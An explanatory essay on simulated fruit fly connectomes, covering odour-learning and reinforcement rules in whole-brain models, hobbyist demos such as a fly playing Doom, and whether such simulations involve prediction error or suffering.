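### From a wiring diagram to a running model

A wiring diagram, or connectome, lists which neurons connect and through how many synapses. It leaves out how strongly each synapse acts, how long a signal takes to cross it and how easily each neuron fires, as Mineault's newsletter article *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) explains.

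In 2024 Shiu and colleagues filled these gaps by giving every neuron in the adult fly's brain the same properties. Each neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts, rises or falls with its inputs and drifts back towards rest. The neuron fires when its voltage passes −45 millivolts. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses times 0.275 millivolts, the only number they fitted. It is positive if the sending neuron's transmitter excites and negative if it inhibits. Each input fades within milliseconds, so a connection acting alone needs roughly 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire.

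The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments in living flies confirmed most of the predictions. But its synapses never changed, so no number of shocks would have changed its response to an odour. Models that did learn, such as the one by Bennett and colleagues, simulated only the mushroom body and used invented patterns of Kenyon cell activity in place of odours.

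### Punishing an odour in a simulated brain

*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) combined the two approaches. Asis, an independent researcher, started from Shiu and colleagues' model of 139,248 neurons and let only the 18,674 connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons change. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

An odour in this model is a burst of random spikes, 80 a second for 0.3 seconds, in the receptor neurons that feed one glomerulus. Asis used two such odours for training, DC2 and D, named after their glomeruli. The model has no sensors for pain or shock, so Asis delivered punishment by making the 12 PPL1 dopamine neurons fire at about 100 spikes a second while the odour was on. Each connection onto an approach output neuron then weakened by this rule:

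weight loss = 0.000005 × Kenyon cell rate × dopamine rate × original weight

If a Kenyon cell fires 50 times a second and the dopamine neurons fire 100 times a second, the connection loses 2.5% of its original strength on each trial. After each trial it also regains 1% of the strength it has lost, so 30 trials would leave it about 64% weaker. The rule depends only on Kenyon cell activity and dopamine, as does plasticity at the synapses in the fly's γ1pedc compartment.

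Asis measured learning as the firing rate of the avoidance output neurons minus that of the approach output neurons, so the score rises when an odour becomes less attractive. The table shows the average change over 30 training trials, in spikes per second.

| Run | Change for DC2 | Change for D |
|---|---|---|
| DC2 with punishment, D without | +11.05 | +1.43 |
| D with punishment, DC2 without | +1.74 | +11.29 |
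| DC2 with punishment, learning rule off | −0.73 | Not given |
| DC2 with punishment, rule reads randomly chosen Kenyon cells | +0.54 | Not given |

The approach neurons' response to DC2 fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second, while the avoidance neurons' response barely changed. Weakening a small number of connections was enough to cause this drop. The changeable connections lost only about 2% of their strength on average, because few Kenyon cells respond to any one odour and the punishment affected only connections onto approach neurons.

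Asis then trained the same simulated brain to avoid D as well. The score for D rose by 9.66, which is 85.5% of the rise in an untrained brain. Most of the shortfall probably arose because the approach neurons' response to D had already fallen somewhat during the DC2 training, rather than because the brain learned less well. Over the whole experiment, that response fell from 12.4 to 1.1 spikes a second, about as far as it would fall in an untrained brain. The brain kept 88% of what it had learned about DC2.

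### Learning, unlearning and learning again

A synapse that can only weaken can't easily unlearn. To test this, Asis connected the brain to a simulated fly body walking along a virtual corridor towards an odour. The dopamine neurons fired just after the fly reached the odour in punishment blocks, and before the odour came back in reversal blocks. Asis compared the weakening rule with a second rule, based on Handler and colleagues' experiments, under which dopamine that arrives before the odour strengthens the synapse.

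With both rules, the fly slowed from 2.14 millimetres a second to about 0.2 after the first punishment block. With the timing rule, it slowed after punishment and recovered to at least 2.07 after reversal in all four cycles. With the weakening rule, its speed recovered to only 0.95 after the first reversal and never rose above 0.32 after that.

The test is cruder than it looks from these numbers, because the drive to the legs was at its maximum three quarters of the time and the fly was either walking at nearly full speed or nearly stopped. Asis repeated the test with a less sensitive link to the legs, and the timing rule again reversed the learning in all four cycles. Reversed pairing without earlier punishment did not make the fly faster than a control, so it failed the criterion Asis had set in advance. The code for this part of the work is not public, so nobody else can check it yet.

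### What the result depends on

Asis wrote the learning rule, injected the punishment and adjusted the brain so that it could tell odours apart. At first, 44 excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe spread activity so widely that every odour produced nearly the same response. Asis reversed the sign of their outputs, which left only 0.7% of Kenyon cells active, and then made the connections into the Kenyon cells eight times as strong. Making them only six times as strong roughly halved the learning about DC2 and cut the later learning about D from 9.66 to 2.58.

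Asis had dropped every connection with fewer than five synapses, another choice that changed a conclusion. Restoring them made the learned change for DC2 about 2.7 times as large, and the avoidance neurons' response to the odour now increased by 4.2 spikes a second instead of 0.1. How much punishment strengthens avoidance in living flies, as well as weakening approach, is unsettled. The model can't help settle this, because its result depends on which small connections the programmer keeps.

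The model also couldn't learn from reward. When Asis stimulated its sugar sensors, none of the 307 PAM dopamine neurons fired. Another group had reported that about 200 of them respond when the model's synapses are stronger, but Asis repeated their protocol and saw at most 17 respond. The five runs of each experiment used the same wiring with different random input, so the result is repeatable in one simulated brain but might not hold in other flies.

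### Punishment without an odour

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a larger model from a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes the map. The model has 172,433 neurons, and its leg motor neurons control a simulated body. They kept Shiu and colleagues' settings and did not fit any parameters. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. When they shuffled the neurons' partners but kept each neuron's number of connections, it reached 18%.

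A rule that the researchers wrote, separate from the network, sets which way the fly turns. It compares the odour on the fly's left and right, then multiplies the result by a number they call valence, which is the activity of the approach output neurons minus that of the avoidance output neurons, divided by a constant. A positive valence turns the fly towards the odour and a negative one turns it away.

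They tested how much the fly's behaviour depends on that number by removing the mushroom body. The fly still walked and avoided walls, but it reached none of three odour sources in any of 20 runs. With the mushroom body still missing, fixing the number at 1.44 made the fly reach all three sources in every run. Fixing it at 0 stopped an intact fly from reaching any. So in this model, behavioural valence towards an odour is a single number that an experimenter can set.

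To add learning, Minnick and colleagues let 8,377 connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons weaken while a reinforcement signal was on. This is a three-factor rule, so a connection weakens only if the output neuron also fires. Each fly had six training episodes of six seconds. Some got the signal with the odour and others got it alone.

| Network | Training | Valence number afterwards | Flies that still reached the odour |
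|---|---|---|---|
| As mapped | Odour and signal | −0.33 | 0 of 20 |
| As mapped | Signal alone | −0.29 | 0 of 20 |
| Adjusted | Odour and signal | −0.53 | 0 of 20 |
| Adjusted | Signal alone | 1.38 | 20 of 20 |

The number was 1.41 in the network as mapped, before training. Punishment without an odour was almost as effective there as punishment with one, so the network had not learned that the odour predicted anything. Tully and Quinn's flies, by contrast, learned to avoid an odour only when the shocks came with it.

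The cause was the same excitatory loop in the antennal lobe that had merged the odours in Asis's model. It kept about two thirds of the Kenyon cells firing even without an odour, so their synapses were always ready to weaken. In a living fly, some of this excitation passes through electrical synapses, which the map does not record. When Minnick and colleagues cut the output of the 105 neurons responsible for the excitation to 15% of its mapped strength, the simulated fly learned only when the odour and the signal came together.

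Learning an association therefore requires both a modulator that changes active synapses and input cells that are quiet when the cue is absent. In the adjusted network, 68% of the Kenyon cells still fired when the simulated fly was in the odour, far more than in a real fly, so the low activity without the odour seems to be what mattered.

Minnick and colleagues also tried a version of the rule that does not depend on the output neuron's firing, which matches recordings from the fly more closely. In the adjusted network, the signal alone now lowered the valence number to 0.90, but all 20 flies still reached the odour, whereas none did after paired training.

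### The male fly's map and the games

On 3 September 2026, Google and its research partners published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. The map includes 166,691 neurons and 124.2 million synapses, according to the Hungarian news site Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026). Because it covers the nerve cord, programmers can follow signals from the senses to the neurons that move the body. The data are free to download, and AI coding tools made it easy to turn them into simulations.

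Three days later, the software engineer Alex Wormuth released a simulated fly that plays the shooting game Doom. Each frame of the game stimulates 3,335 light-sensitive neurons that respond to brightness and 811 that respond to colour, according to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026). The program translates the resulting activity into turning, moving and shooting. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons of the PPL101 type, according to a post by Wormuth that Gizmodo (2026) quotes.

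PPL101 is a catalogue name for the PPL1 dopamine neuron that supplies γ1pedc, the compartment where flies learn quickly about punishment, so Wormuth chose a suitable part of the fly for teaching it about harm. *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, an article on the Russian games site PlayGround.ru, reports that the stimulation changes almost 4,200 connections onto that compartment's output neuron.

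The fly does not seem to have learned to play. The character still wasn't surviving after thousands of rounds, and PlayGround.ru reports that an earlier version failed tests of conditioning. In a New York Times report that appeared in Business Standard as *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), Wormuth said the fly had killed an enemy but probably had not learned that killing helps it win. According to the same report, the dopamine arrives when the fly kills an enemy, which conflicts with Wormuth's post. In a real fly these neurons signal punishment, so a fly that got the pulse after a kill would learn to avoid what it had just done.

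A fly's mushroom body may also be poorly suited to this task. Most of its Kenyon cells respond to odours, and a shot that hits the character may result from a mistake made several seconds earlier. In *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn*, Downes (2026) describes building a fly that plays the video game Pong, which also did not learn. Downes's explanation is that a wiring diagram does not automatically give a working circuit for a task the brain didn't evolve to do.

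Wormuth's next project gave a simulated fly $100 to trade bitcoin. A profit activates 15 reward neurons and a loss activates two punishment neurons. According to Qubit, the fly was $1 ahead after a day. Bitcoin's price can easily move by 1% in a day, so this gain is not evidence of learning.

### Does the signal depend on the prediction?

All three simulated flies learn from raw reinforcement signals, which don't depend on what the fly predicts. Asis stimulated the dopamine neurons at the same rate on every training trial. Minnick and colleagues' signal is a switch in the program, not the output of simulated dopamine neurons. In the Doom game, damage triggers the same kind of stimulation whether or not the fly could have predicted it. A fly that learned to dodge would receive fewer pulses, but each would be as strong as before.

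The bitcoin fly comes closer because it has separate signals for gains and losses. But a gain measures a trade's outcome, not the difference between that outcome and what the fly expected. A trader who was certain of making ten dollars and made only one would have a profit but a negative prediction error.

Learning in these models can slow even though the teaching signal stays constant. In Asis's model, the score for DC2 levelled off by about the twentieth trial because the approach neurons had little activity left to lose. In Minnick and colleagues' three-factor rule, each synapse weakens more slowly as its output neuron falls silent. A researcher who saw only these learning curves might conclude that the models compute prediction errors.

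A much smaller program does compute prediction errors. It needs two output units, one for approach and one for avoidance, and feedback from them to the teaching signals, as Bennett and colleagues proposed. Its punishment signal shrinks as it learns to expect a shock and drops below baseline when the shock fails to come, whereas a punishment signal of fixed size does neither.

If felt valence is prediction error, this program has it and Asis's simulated brain of 139,248 neurons does not. Another version of Berg's thesis compares an outcome with a goal instead of an expectation. On that version, a fixed punishment pulse that changes synapses might count as valence. If it did, the Doom fly would feel something bad each time it was shot, but it would never feel anything good, because its program has no reward signal.

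The mapped brains contain connections that could carry feedback from output neurons to dopamine neurons. Asis's rule uses the simulated dopamine neurons' own firing rate, but the simulation forces those neurons to fire, so the rest of the brain has little influence over the rate. A better test would give the model a shock input that reaches the dopamine neurons through other cells, then check whether their response to the shock shrinks as the odour comes to predict it reliably. *Dopaminergic Modulation of Mushroom Body Output Neurons Mediates Nociception-Induced Escape in Drosophila* proposes that signals from pain-sensing neurons reach some PPL1 and PAM neurons in living flies, although eLife's editors judged the evidence incomplete. Minnick and colleagues also suggest letting their network's own dopamine neurons produce the learning signal.

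### Could the simulated flies be suffering?

The games made some people uncomfortable. One Reddit user called them torture, and someone else built a simulated heaven where the flies could roam flowering meadows and choose from endless fruit trees. Mineault answers that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

One of Mineault's reasons is that most of the demos whose code he could find don't run a full loop from sensing to moving. A fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, for example, had trained so heavily on one song that it hardly used what it saw. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the wiring diagram, and that controller may produce most of the behavior. Mineault also stresses how much biology the models leave out. Qubit similarly describes the map as a record of which neurons connect, not of what happens in a working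 brain.

These are good reasons to reject the claim that a fly is trapped in the computer. They are weaker against the view that a simple learning signal is enough for feeling, because on that view the missing biology doesn't matter. Minnick and colleagues' fly also runs a full loop, although the researchers wrote the rules that connect the brain to the body.

Theories that require more than learning give clearer reasons for doubt. Barron and Klein's theory requires a working model of the body moving through space, which they locate in the central complex in insects. Minnick and colleagues' network contains the central complex's wiring, but when they stimulated three of the complex's regions one at a time, nothing elsewhere in the network responded. In that test, the wiring did not provide the model the theory requires. Most of the three regions' outputs inhibit other neurons, which has no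 effect on neurons that are already silent.

Eon, a company that built another virtual fly, takes a different view from Mineault. According to an earlier Gizmodo article, Eon sees its fly as an early, imperfect form of mind uploading and believes that a perfect simulation of a brain would be conscious. Even if Eon is right about perfect simulations, we can infer little from that about current models, which are far from perfect.

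The blogger Matt Webb (not the Webb who surveyed mushroom body models) writes in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026) that the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient, but he still feels "moral queasiness" about it. He takes it seriously because the map came from a living animal and because there is a small chance that future sentient software will descend from it. He also worries about how people who treat a fly's map as a toy will treat a cat's, or a human baby's. He doesn't want the experiments to stop, but he wants people to start practising respect.

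Webb's concern doesn't depend on whether the fly feels anything now. But he also guesses that a sentient AI would have to run continuously as one individual and learn, because "experience and learning are basically the same thing". The Doom fly partly fits that description, since it runs around the clock in a single session and its synapses change, but there is no evidence that these changes amount to learning.

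### Comparing the learners

The table compares the animals with Asis's model and the two-unit program. "Gated plasticity" means a teaching signal controls whether active synapses change. "Opposing channels" means separate signals for good and bad outcomes.

| Learner | Gated plasticity | Prediction error | Opposing channels | Lasting state | Control of many behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | Yes | Disputed: behaviour suggests it, recordings are mixed | Yes | Yes, but not shown to track errors | Yes |
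| Honeybee | Yes | Partial evidence, for rewards | Probably | Probably, after shaking | Unknown; bumblebees show changes in at least two |
| Roundworm | Yes | Unknown; a raw signal is enough | Unclear: serotonin can signal infection or food | Yes, hunger | Yes |
| Severed rat spinal cord | Unknown; no separate modulator identified | Disputed | None known | Yes, up to 48 hours | No, reflexes only |
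| Asis's whole-brain model | Yes, by a rule Asis wrote | No | No, only punishment works | No | No, only walking speed tested |
| Two-unit program | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Two simple additions would fill the program's missing entries in the table. Storing one more number, a running average of its errors as in Eldar and Niv's model, would give it a lasting state. If that number also scaled how fast a simulated body walked, how much it ate and how readily it fled, the state would control many behaviours. The program would then meet every condition in the table with fewer than ten stored numbers for a single odour, and would meet the prediction-error condition more clearly than any of the animals do.
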